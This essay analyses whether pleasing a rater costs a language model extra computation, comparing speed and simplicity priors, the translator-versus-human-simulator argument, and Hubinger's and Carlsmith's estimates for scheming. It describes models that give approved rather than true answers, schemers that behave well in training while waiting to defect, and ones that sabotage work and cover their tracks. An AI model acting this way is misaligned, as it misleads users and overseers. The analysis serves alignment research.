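# Is modeling the evaluator really an extra computational step for a language model?

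## What would it mean for modeling the evaluator to cost extra?

Large language models are programs that write text, and the companies that build them train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Those people are sometimes wrong, so a model may learn to give whatever answers get good ratings instead of true answers. The two usually coincide, so developers can't tell from the ratings alone which habit the model has learned. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend) have looked for something else that would favor true answers. One candidate is a penalty for computation. The hope is that a model that pleases its evaluator has to predict the evaluator as well as do the task, so a large enough penalty would favor an honest model.

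The claim that modeling the evaluator takes extra resources could refer to several kinds of resources. To judge the claim, we need a rough picture of how language models learn and what they use when they run.

### How the rater enters training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of human writing through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The writing includes textbooks, but also reviews, quarrels and people's reactions to advice.

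A pretrained model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers fine-tune it in a second, much smaller round of training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, people judge them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the kinds of answers people approved more likely. Because people are slow and expensive, a second model usually learns to imitate their judgments and evaluates most of the answers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this kind of training in passing as optimizing text "to look good to humans". The person or system whose judgment supplies the training signal is called the rater, or evaluator, and the judgment is called the verdict.

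Suppose a man with weak kidneys takes four prescription drugs and asks whether he can add a fifth, and at what dose. An expert would need about an hour to check an answer, because each pair of drugs may interact and the kidneys affect how long each drug stays in the blood. The rater has two minutes, so she reads the answer, perhaps looks up one of the drugs, notices whether the answer sounds competent and includes advice to see a doctor, and then rates it.

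An honest policy works out what is true and reports it, while a rater-pleasing policy gives whatever answer the rater will approve. This definition deliberately leaves open how the rater-pleasing policy arrives at its answer. The policy need not represent the rater in detail or reason about her. A habit of sounding confident would qualify if the rater approves confident answers.

Suppose the rater's two-minute verdict is right on ninety out of a hundred such questions (the numbers are invented). On those ninety, the approved answer is the true one, so a competent honest policy and a competent rater-pleasing policy both get full marks. On the other ten, the rater rejects the truth or approves a mistake, and only the rater-pleasing policy scores. It therefore wins by a hundred to ninety, unless the developers can find those ten questions and remove them, in which case the two policies tie at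 ninety out of ninety. The score never favors the honest policy, so any advantage for honesty has to come from something other than the score.

### What a model spends on an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing text through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Every forward pass runs the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy, and does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length. A model that ignored the evaluator entirely would still run every layer. So within a single forward pass, "extra" computation means something like taking up room in the layers that another computation could have used.

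Running cost is the computation a model does each time it produces an answer. One can count either the total operations or the steps that must happen one after another, and the two counts can differ greatly. Adding up 1,024 numbers always takes 1,023 additions. A single clerk has to do them in sequence, but a roomful of clerks can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Ten is the task's serial depth, the length of the longest chain in which each step has to wait for the one before.

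Transformers are built like the roomful of clerks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure serial depth by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations and finding the longest path from input to output. They generally can't find the exact minimum depth, so they compute upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps at one billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so a model with 27 times the parameters has a bound only about 2.6 times as high.

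Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a closely related measure in a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal vectors, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes about 82 steps. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the multiplications in a layer but adds only four steps to its depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the model's depth, so layer count is a reasonable proxy for how many sequential steps fit into one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in recent years among models whose designs are public, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps.

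Developers have also added serial steps by letting the model write out its reasoning before answering (its "chain of thought"). Each token goes back in as input to the next forward pass, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain a thousand passes long. The time and money required grow in proportion. Writing out the reasoning also changes what the model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, some problems that are tractable step by step, including certain planning problems, have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. The drug question is a little like this. The safe dose of the fifth drug depends on how fast the body clears it, which may depend on another of the drugs, whose level depends on the kidneys.

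Some newer designs make the limit on a single pass less clear. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and latent-reasoning designs feed internal states back in where an ordinary model would feed in words. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, may be looped. They also cite a statement by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, from 2023. So a single pass is still limited for now, though nobody outside the companies can say exactly where the limit lies.

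All of this concerns the computation needed to run a procedure. Storing a procedure also takes parameters or bits, whether or not it ever runs. A lookup table can need very little computation but a huge amount of storage. Imagine a pharmacy that stocks a thousand drugs and keeps a printed answer about interactions for every possible set of five. Finding an answer takes almost no work, but the table has about 8.25 trillion entries. A textbook on how drugs interact fits on a shelf but takes an hour to apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit only circuits of moderate size in their definition, because a giant lookup table can imitate any function at low depth.

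Much of the dispute depends on whether we count all the computation needed to model the rater or only the marginal computation, meaning what it adds to everything the model computes anyway. If the model already needs some fact about people to read the patient's question properly, using that fact again to guess the rater's reaction takes almost no extra computation. Storage has a similar effect. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) considers a model that deceives its trainers and therefore has to know what the training rewards. If the model can store that knowledge, a penalty on computation applies only to looking it up, not to working it out afresh each time. Building a model of the rater from nothing could therefore take a great deal of computation, but that would tell us little about how much a particular network needs to consult one.

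### Simplicity priors and speed priors

When several procedures fit the training data equally well, something else must determine which one training finds. Theorists describe this as a prior, a weighting over procedures that is in place before the data come in. The weighting can favor procedures with shorter descriptions (a simplicity prior) or procedures that take less computation to run (a speed prior).

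Both ideas come from the mathematical theory of prediction. The standard simplicity prior, which dates from the 1960s and is due to Ray Solomonoff, gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, regardless of how long the program runs. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed an alternative that gives little weight to data that take long to compute. As *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) restated it, the founding postulate of this prior is that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t.

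In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study a variant of Schmidhuber's speed prior in which a program's penalty is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the penalty as one more bit of program. For example, one program might have 1,000 bits and run for 2³⁰ steps, while another has 1,010 bits and runs for 2¹⁵ steps. Solomonoff's prior, which depends only on length, gives the first program 1,024 times the weight of the second. Under the variant, the penalties are 1,030 and 1,025, so the second program gets 32 times the weight of the first. But Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original prior in effect counts length twice. The penalties then become 2,030 and 2,035, so the two speed priors rank these programs in opposite orders.

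These penalties are also surprisingly small. If predicting the rater doubled a program's running time, the variant would add only one bit to the program's penalty.

Alignment writers use the term more loosely. Hubinger uses it for a class of penalties on a circuit's size, its depth, or the number of steps a program takes, counted as the maximum over all inputs or the average over some typical set. These are usually combined with a penalty on description length. The choice of penalty affects whether modeling the rater is penalized. Under a penalty on maximum steps, computation about raters on easy questions adds nothing as long as some harder question already sets the maximum. Under a penalty on average steps, it adds to the penalty every time. Computation that the model can do in parallel with its other work increases a penalty on size but not one on depth.

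Circuit size fits awkwardly among speed priors because, as Hubinger acknowledges, the number of gates in a circuit is also a kind of description length. One commenter on his post objected that calling it a speed prior was nonstandard, and the objection seems fair. The same overlap exists in an ordinary neural network, where nearly every stored parameter is also used in the arithmetic of each pass. People arguing about "computation" in such a network can therefore switch between the amount of arithmetic and the description length without noticing.

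A speed prior doesn't particularly favor truth either. Hubinger gives the example of a program that learns to predict balls bouncing around in a box, from training data in which balls mostly hit their near neighbors. The simplest program has one rule for a collision between any two balls, while the fastest checks only neighboring balls and fails as soon as the balls start to mix. He grants that more varied training data would reduce the problem. In medicine, a similar procedure could check only the two or three interactions that came up often in training. It would be faster than the honest policy, and a rater with two minutes might never notice what it skipped.

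### On top of the answer, or in place of it

In the example of the man with the five drugs, a rater-pleasing model might work through the interactions, arrive at a dose, and then predict whether a hurried rater will approve of it, changing the answer if she won't. Such a model does all the computation the honest policy does, plus the operations needed to predict the rater's reaction and revise the answer. If the prediction has to wait for the medical conclusion, it also adds serial steps. The hope that penalizing computation would favor honesty assumes a model that works this way.

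The model might also never work through the pharmacology. The rater didn't either, and her verdict depends on what she could see in two minutes: the tone, the layout, a familiar drug name, and the advice to consult a doctor. These surface cues predict her verdict but don't establish whether the answer is true. If they predict it well enough, the model can use them to produce an answer that will pass, and predicting the rater replaces the more demanding computation. A penalty on computation would then push the model toward pleasing the rater.

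Mixed cases may well be the most common. Suppose the rater always looks up only the fifth drug. A model that pleases her has to get that drug right, so it must do some real pharmacology, but it can skip checking the other four. Whether it uses more or less computation than the honest policy depends on whether identifying the drug she will check takes more or less computation than checking the other four.

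## Why did researchers think pleasing the evaluator would cost more?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, makes the most careful case that honesty could save computation. It describes an imaginary building that protects a diamond and is full of cameras and machinery that an AI controls. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the cameras will show if the AI carries out the plan. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to end well.

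Some plans only seem to end well, such as one that lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The swap must show up somewhere in the predictor's internal state, or the predictor couldn't predict the footage correctly, but the people watching see a diamond on a pedestal and approve. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in situations that people can't follow.

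### The translator and the simulator

To work out what the reporter might learn, the researchers suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of possible facts (nodes), with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means fixing the facts one has observed and computing how probable all the others are. The two nets can have different nodes. A person might have one node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space.

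Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the conclusions the predictor has already reached into human terms. Here it would go through the points in space, find the diamond, and report which of the person's categories that point falls into. They worry that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which takes only the plan and the footage, runs inference in the human net, and reports what a person who saw that footage would conclude. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

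The translator is an honest policy. The simulator is the most deliberate kind of rater-pleasing policy, because it represents the rater and works through her reasoning.

As in the drug example, any mistake by the people who label the training questions favors the policy that pleases the rater, which here is the simulator. Christiano and colleagues set these mistakes aside because they think developers have plausible ways to remove them from the training set, and that training a translator is hard enough without them. With no mistakes in the labels, both reporters get a perfect training score, so the researchers add a penalty to the score and look for a kind that would be smaller for the translator.

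### Penalizing computation time

The first proposal is to penalize longer descriptions. This should favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the two nets. But the dictionary can be any length. It could be short if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but if the predictor works with atoms or physical fields, the entry for finding the people in a room could be very long. For a large enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model of a person.

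The next strategy, "penalize computation time", is based on a similar intuition. The simulator has to run inference through the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can more or less look the answer up. Size is a problem here too. If the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes, and answering a question means doing something with many of them, the lookup could take a lot of computation. The human net doesn't grow with the predictor, so if the simulator's computation time were fixed, a big enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator.

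However, the amount of computation the simulator needs depends on who labels the training questions. Christiano and colleagues had already considered letting a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits one. An onlooker who thinks of only three others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that predicted his opinion would get the question wrong. To match the operator's labels, the simulator has to reason like an onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses. Realistic situations have so many possibilities that no amount of computation covers them all, and each extra bit of computation improves the answers a little.

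The predictor has to do a lot of inference to predict the footage correctly. The translator can reuse the results, so it only needs extra computation to convert them into human terms. A larger predictor does more inference, which gives the translator more to reuse, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that this benefit might keep pace with the growing dictionary.

The researchers' own counterexample is that inference in the human net may not be very hard on the questions that come up in training. If the simulator could do that inference exactly, the amount of computation it needs would be fixed again, and training would eventually favor it over the translator. Exact inference is implausible in general, because the world contains things like encrypted messages, which nobody can read without the key. But the translator may not be able to read them either, in which case they give it no advantage.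 The developers therefore need training questions that are hard to answer by human-style inference but easy to answer from what the predictor has worked out. Translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator, or training will make that other change instead.

Despite this, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the counterexample "offers much more hope" than the counterexamples to their earlier strategies. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage, and left the search for one to further research. They would also count it as success if the best reporter contained a direct translator somewhere inside it, even if honesty wasn't the best policy on every question, because they thought the hardest part was finding any question to which direct translation was the answer. They also suggested checking the reporter's answers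 against one another to make the simulator's task harder, and described a case in which a reporter can determine what people will believe before it determines what is true.

The argument is ingenious, but I doubt that its cost estimate carries over to ordinary training from ratings.

The simulator needs a lot of computation because it has to match labels from an operator who knows what she did. The rater in the drug example lacks that inside knowledge and has only two minutes to judge what she can see in the answer. A model can therefore predict her verdict without imitating an ideally thorough pharmacist.

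The simulator may also save some computation by reusing the predictor's knowledge of people. A predictor needs some of this knowledge to predict footage of rooms with people in them, and Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that a good predictor's starting assumptions would include everything it has learned about human psychology.

Hubinger, who wrote *Musings on the Speed Prior* partly in reply, finds the argument fragile for another reason. A strong enough penalty on running time alone favors a lookup table, so developers also have to penalize description length. The translator's long dictionary then counts against it again, so the translator is favored only if the time it saves outweighs its extra length. Hubinger reports finding many penalties that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity term.

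Filan and colleagues studied a speed prior that treats each doubling of running time like one extra bit of description. Under this prior, a translator a thousand times faster than the simulator would have an advantage of only about ten bits, slightly more than it takes to store one letter of ordinary computer text. If the translator's description were more than ten bits longer than the simulator's, the prior would favor the simulator. A prior that weighted time more heavily would allow the translator a longer description, but someone would have to find the right weighting.

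### Deception as an extra step

A related argument concerns a model that has a goal its developers don't share and predicts that they will alter the model if they find out. Such a model might behave well throughout training so that it can pursue its goal later. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming.

Hubinger sets out the case that a speed prior, which favors models that need less computation, would work against a deceptive model, since planning to deceive is "one step removed" from planning the task. An honest model and a deceptive one both have to work out how to do what training rewards, but the deceptive model also has to work out that doing it would serve its hidden goal. If both had barely enough computation for the task itself, this extra step would keep the deceptive model from finishing.

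But Hubinger points out that a model can store its conclusion, just as an ambitious employee doesn't have to plan his career afresh every morning. He also repeats his objection about the simplicity term, that the honest model may need a longer description. His remaining objection applies to models that solve a problem by searching for a procedure and then running it. The quickest search tends to find whatever procedure is easiest to reach, which is likely to be a simple one, and Hubinger thinks simple procedures are especially likely to be deceptive. Penalizing the whole model's computation could therefore select for simplicity inside it. He still concludes that favoring speed more would probably make models safer, though perhaps also less capable.

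An anonymous post from 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, takes up the question of storage by comparing three designs:

- The honest design stores a good stand-in for the training objective and pursues it.
- The simple deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own. On every task it has to work out again that it should pass training, and what training rewards.
- The fast deceiver stores what the honest design stores, plus its own goal and a test for whether it has left training. The test might be whether anyone has managed to factor a particular enormous number.

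The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest design. The simple deceiver is shorter but slower, so whether it beats the honest design depends on whether storing a fact takes more resources than rediscovering it. The author guesses that rediscovery takes more, because a search for the right fact has to consider wrong ones along the way. Chess programs offer loose evidence, since a few years of improvements in their stored rules of thumb help as much as an exponential increase in computing power. The author calls this intuition vague and accepts that the speed penalty may vanish if a model has memory that lasts from one task to the next, because it can then make the deduction once and reuse it.

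This is hard to apply to raters because the "honest" design is the one that pursues whatever training rewards. If training rewards approval, a model that tells the rater exactly what she wants to hear fits that description, and a penalty that eliminated both deceivers would leave it in place.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to quantify how much more reasoning schemers have to do than other models. He wanted to know whether this outweighs a possible advantage of schemers. In his account, almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training can produce a model with one that takes few parameters to specify.

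Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. A schemer takes at least ten steps to decide that it should do well in training, and it can't start on the task until it has decided, so scheming uses up at least 0.1% of the steps. He also assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so scheming saves at most a million parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation that scheming uses up is therefore at least a thousand times the share of parameters it saves, and Carlsmith thinks it would be strange for the smaller share to outweigh the larger one.

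Carlsmith thinks even the million parameters is a generous estimate. Suppose the model already has about a quadrillion concepts (2⁵⁰) and only needs to point at one of them. A fifty-bit label can pick out any one concept, so at one parameter per bit, the pointer takes about fifty parameters. He lists "what humans would approve of" among the concepts a sophisticated model would already have. If he is right, aiming a model at approval adds almost nothing to the length of its description.

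The divisions are correct, but the 0.1% depends heavily on what counts as a step. If each layer performs one step, ten steps are 1% of the total in a 1,000-layer network. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, in which case ten steps would be over 8%. Counting elementary operations, as Sheffield and colleagues do, gives about 82 steps per layer for the model dimensions used earlier. A 1,000-layer network then has about 82,000 steps, so ten are roughly 0.012%. These estimates span a factor of several hundred, though the lowest is probably too low, because a single elementary operation seems too small to count as a step in reasoning about one's future.

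Carlsmith also describes the 0.1% as a share of compute, but it is strictly a share of serial depth. The two are equal only if the rest of the network is idle while the schemer decides. A transformer can do many things at once, so a small part of it could handle the scheming while the rest began the task. Carlsmith acknowledges this and adds that his calculation may not fit models that loop or have memory. He also notes that a conclusion held in memory starts to resemble one stored in the parameters, so some of the computation saved may be offset by a longer description of the model.

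Comparing the two percentages also assumes that training weighs a percent of computation about as heavily as a percent of parameters. Under the speed prior from Filan and colleagues, running 0.1% longer adds about 0.0014 bits to the penalty, while a million extra parameters add a million bits even at one bit each. The penalty for the parameters is nearly 700 million times larger, so this prior would strongly favor the simpler goal. Real training may follow neither this formula nor the assumption that the two percentages count equally.

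Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy" and says that differences this small could easily disappear among other influences on training. A later post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, includes a forecast along these lines for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length. The post gives a 75% chance that, if someone started such a model off with a short passage of scheming in its written reasoning, a similar amount of training would fail to remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty on length. No experimental result yet supports this forecast.

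### Deciding, predicting and checking

These arguments treat several kinds of extra work as one. A model might have to decide that pleasing the rater serves its purposes, and it might have to predict what the rater will approve. If it has a hidden goal, it also has to check whether it is time to stop cooperating.

Carlsmith's 0.1% figure covers only the deciding. He gives no figure for checking, but suspects it takes more computation. He compares a schemer to someone planning a crime in a state where the police watch everyone, set traps, and control much of the information people receive. That person can decide once to become a criminal, but has to judge every apparent opportunity separately. A model that checks too little may miss its chance or walk into a trap, but checking too much leaves less capacity for the task and may lower its score.

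Carlsmith also considers schemers that sabotage their developers' work during training and then have to cover their tracks. A murderer has to invent a story about where she was that night and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can just remember. Much of the intuition that lying takes extra effort probably comes from cases like this. It seems right when somebody is going to investigate, but a rater who reads an answer for two minutes and moves on does little investigating.

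To answer the question about the fifth drug, a schemer has to decide to cooperate for now, predict which answer the rater will approve, and check whether this is an opportunity to do something else. A model that seeks approval for its own sake only has to make the prediction, because it has no further goal for the approval to serve and no opportunity to wait for. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes a similar point about reward-seeking, describing it as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that has merely picked up the habit of sounding confident may not predict the rater's response at all, or at least not explicitly.

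Carlsmith's figure doesn't include the computation needed to predict the verdict. He compares the schemer with, among others, a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Both have to work out what will earn reward, so that computation cancels. Hubinger's extra step doesn't include it either, since that step is the deduction that cooperating is worthwhile. The simple deceiver in the anonymous post does something a little closer to predicting the verdict, because it has to rediscover what training rewards, but knowing that training rewards approval isn't enough to know whether this rater will approve this dose.

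Only Christiano and colleagues count predicting the verdict itself as extra computation for the rater-pleasing policy. In their case, the prediction takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to match an operator who knows which of a hundred weaknesses she exploited. With an ordinary rater, the amount of computation depends on how much of her reasoning the model has to reproduce, and she may not do much reasoning in two minutes.

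## When is the verdict cheaper to predict than the truth?

A model can win the rater's approval in several ways, and some take far more computation than others. We can compare four policies for answering questions like the one about the fifth drug by the average computation each uses when run, in arbitrary units, and by its misses, the number of answers per hundred that the rater rejects.

- The honest policy works out the truth, at a cost of T. It misses a times in a hundred, because the rater sometimes rejects a true answer.
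- The cue policy uses only surface cues such as tone and layout. It costs S, which is less than T on a hard question, and misses b times, which is more than a.
- The adjusting policy works out the truth and then consults an error model, the part of the model that represents where and how raters go wrong. Where the rater would reject the truth, it gives her what she wants. It costs T + e and never misses.
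- The simulating policy runs through the rater's own reasoning to find out what she will approve. It costs R and never misses.

Only the rater's predictable mistakes affect how the four policies compare. If the rater sometimes clicks the wrong button at random, all four lose those verdicts equally. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post about training an AI to answer questions honestly, also gives "predictable errors" in the training data as one reason such training might fail.

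Now suppose training finds the policy with the lowest value of

cost + μ × misses

where μ is the amount of computation training will accept to avoid one more miss. If training penalizes computation heavily, μ is small. In their sample code, Christiano and colleagues put the weight on the other term, adding λ times the penalty to the reporter's error. Minimizing their sum comes to the same thing with μ = 1/λ, so a heavy penalty means a large λ and a small μ.

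### Where honesty wins

The honest policy beats the cue policy if T + μa is less than S + μb, which rearranges to

μ > (T − S) / (b − a)

The numerator is the extra computation that honesty requires, and the denominator is the number of misses it avoids. If this is too much computation per avoided miss for training to favor honesty, the model learns to rely on cues.

The honest policy beats the adjusting policy if T + μa is less than T + e, or

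μ < e / a

Above that value, the misses matter enough that training will add the error model to remove them. The honest policy beats the simulating policy only if R > T + μa.

Suppose T is 20, S is 5, a is 10 and b is 25. These numbers, like the others in this comparison, are invented for illustration. The honest policy then uses 15 more units than the cue policy and avoids 15 misses, so μ has to be above 1 for the honest policy to do better. If the error model uses 15 units, μ also has to be below 15/10, so the honest policy is the best choice only when μ is between 1 and 1.5.

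| Policy | Cost | Misses per 100 | Total at μ = 0.5 | Total at μ = 1.2 | Total at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 10 | 25 | 32 | 40 |
| Cues only | 5 | 25 | 17.5 | 35 | 55 |
| Truth plus error model | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

At μ = 1.2, the honest policy has the lowest total of the three, and it does best overall if simulating the rater takes more than 32 units of computation. At μ = 0.5, where the penalty on computation is heavier, the cue policy does best. At μ = 2, where the penalty is lighter, the adjusting policy does best. A heavier penalty therefore makes honesty more competitive with working out the truth and then adjusting it, but less competitive with never working out the truth at all.

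The range between the two limits on μ easily disappears. If the error model takes 3 units instead of 15, μ has to be above 1 and below 0.3 for the honest policy to have the lowest total, which is impossible. The cue policy has the lowest total up to μ = 0.72, and the adjusting policy does from there on. Even at the crossover, where both total 23, the honest policy totals 27.2. With the other numbers unchanged, the honest policy can have the lowest total at some μ only if the error model takes more than 10 units, half as many as working out the truth, and the simulating policy takes more than 30.

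This comparison still favors honesty too much, because it assumes the model learns either all of the rater's errors or none. Six of the ten misses might happen because the rater rejects any dose below the one on the package leaflet, although weak kidneys often call for less. A model could learn just that habit and give the leaflet dose whenever the safe dose is lower. If the adjustment takes 1 unit, the policy takes 21 and misses four times. At μ = 1.2 its total is 25.8, well below the honest policy's 32, even if predicting all ten misses would still take 15 units. Honesty therefore has to beat the simplest useful adjustment as well as the complete error model, which here requires μ to be below 1/6. Honesty does best when the rater's mistakes follow no simple pattern.

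### What a model of people does to the window

A model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to predict the rater, which lowers both e and S. A lower e reduces the upper limit on μ, and a lower S raises the lower limit, so the window narrows. If S falls from 5 to 1, the lower limit rises from 1 to 19/15, or about 1.27. At μ = 1.2, the cue policy now totals 31 and beats the honest policy. A window now remains only if the error model takes more than about 12.7 units.

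The honest policy also needs some model of people, because it has to choose which of many true things to tell this patient, in words he understands. The error model's extra computation is therefore only what it requires beyond that work.

The extra computation can be smaller still if we count serial steps instead of operations. While working on the pharmacology, a network can also look for signs that the rater will make a mistake, because many of those signs are in the question. Only the final comparison has to wait for the dose. The adjusting policy may therefore need barely more serial steps than the honest one, even if it uses noticeably more arithmetic.

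More reliable raters widen the window. Suppose the rater's predictable mistakes fall from ten in a hundred to two, with S = 5 and the low-compute error model (e = 3) as before. If the cue policy still misses 25 times, honesty wins when μ is between 15/23, or about 0.65, and 3/2. This range exists only if the simulating policy doesn't take too little compute. With these values, the window opens once the mistakes fall below about 4.2 in a hundred. Careful raters probably also catch more of the answers that merely look good, which would raise b and widen the window further.

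If raters make no mistakes, a is zero and the upper limit disappears. An error model then has nothing to predict, so any computation it takes is wasted, and the claim that modeling the evaluator is an extra step is correct for the adjusting policy. But even with a = 0, the cue policy still wins if μ is below 15/25, or 0.6, and the simulating policy still wins if R is less than T.

### When the model already has the answer

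All this assumes that the honest policy has to use extra computation to work out the truth. Defenders of the speed prior can reply that it often doesn't, because the model has already computed the relevant facts for some other purpose and honesty only requires retrieving them. The diamond example reused the predictor's inference for this reason, and the same reasoning can apply to more ordinary systems.

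*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a hypothetical AI that learns to make money and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. It buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, having inferred that executives of the companies have been talking for a month. If somebody asks what is going on, the AI has already made that inference in order to trade, so the only extra work in answering honestly is putting it into words.

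Suppose finding the truth takes 3 units of computation, simulating the rater (S) takes 5, and the error model takes 3. The honest policy now takes less computation than the cue policy and misses less often, so it does better at every μ. It also beats the adjusting policy, which needs both the truth and the error model, as long as μ is below 0.3. At μ = 0.2, for example, the totals are 5 for the honest policy, 10 for the cue policy and 6 for the adjusting policy. A heavy penalty on computation then favors honesty, as people hoped, unless simulating the rater takes fewer than 5 units.

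This works only if several conditions hold. First, the model must already have needed the fact for something other than answering the question. The trade required the merger forecast, and predicting the vault's footage requires working out whether anyone has swapped the diamond. But a chatbot doesn't need the safe dose of a fifth drug until a patient asks for it. The honest policy then has to do the full computation T, and this is probably true for many of the questions people ask chatbots.

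Reading off the fact must also take little computation. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. Their predictor keeps track of every cell. The people in this world see only the total count of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. Each object is an exact pattern of cells. To check whether an object is in a certain place, the translator has to match every cell of the pattern, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much work. The simulator works from the block counts, which they assume get coarser as the objects get bigger, so its work grows more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, reading off the truth then takes more computation than inferring what a person would conclude.

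Finally, the rater's opinion must take more computation to obtain than the truth. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Paul Christiano, describes two models that differ only in their last step. Both build a picture of the world from their input and deduce what follows from it. The honest model then translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The other model searches its deductions for a statement of how a person would answer the question, and repeats that answer. It can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. If the deductions already include the person's answer, R is roughly the computation needed to look it up, and the honest policy loses its advantage.

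The post is about description length, since the honest model has to store a mapping between its internal language and ordinary language, like the translator's dictionary. But a model that includes people should contain a lot of information about how they use words, and the post concludes that the honest model could very plausibly borrow the mapping from there, so reuse may help honesty as well. The borrowing could still fail if the model represents people neuron by neuron, because the mapping would then be hard to extract. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, mistakes included, the simplest way to borrow the mapping would copy the mistakes too, and the supposedly honest model would answer as a mistaken person would.

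### When the verdict is settled first

The verdict depends only on what the rater sees, while the truth may depend on much more. A model predicting the verdict can therefore ignore any fact that doesn't affect what the rater sees, such as whether a thief has swapped the real object for a convincing fake.

Predicting the verdict often takes less computation than working out the truth, but not always. Seven times eight takes one step to work out, while predicting whether a distracted rater will mark 56 as correct may be much harder. Predicting the verdict reduces computation most when the question is hard and the rater sees little of what makes it hard.

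Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a model could predict the verdict before finding out the truth. It is a counterexample to one of their own proposals. That proposal starts from the order in which the predictor works things out. Roughly, the predictor follows events forward in time and produces the footage last. The translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait, because people's opinion may depend on a later clue, such as a tear in a fake screen that the robber put in front of the camera.

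The proposal therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor does to produce whatever the reporter reads. The penalty is larger when the reporter relies on "downstream" facts, which come late in that computation. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's earliest inputs and redo everything else without penalty.

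If the predictor is so big that working out even one more fact takes an enormous amount of computation, the reporter can save a lot of computation by looking for an argument that settles the answer early. An honest reporter would accept only arguments about where the diamond is, but a faster one would stop as soon as it could show that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe it is.

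The two come apart when a skilled robber plans a theft:

1. Before touching the diamond, he tampers with the camera so that it will go on showing the diamond in place whatever happens.
2. He leaves no clue that anyone could notice, and he will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected.
3. The predictor hasn't yet worked out whether he will take it. What it has worked out already guarantees that nobody watching will think he did.
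4. The faster reporter says the diamond is safe and stops. The honest reporter has to pay for more of the predictor's computation until it knows whether the robber went through with it.

This can happen even if the people who label the training questions make no mistakes. The error model is useless in that case, but the shortcut only has to save time on some question where the label is right. A question where a robber tampered with the camera and then lost his nerve would be enough, since the diamond is still there and is correctly labeled as present. In terms of the four policies, a is zero and R has fallen below T, so honesty loses at every μ.

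Similarly, if the rater of the drug question only ever looks up the fifth drug, then before working out any interactions the model can predict that she won't check how the other four interact. She will then give the same verdict on any dose that looks normal for the fifth drug.

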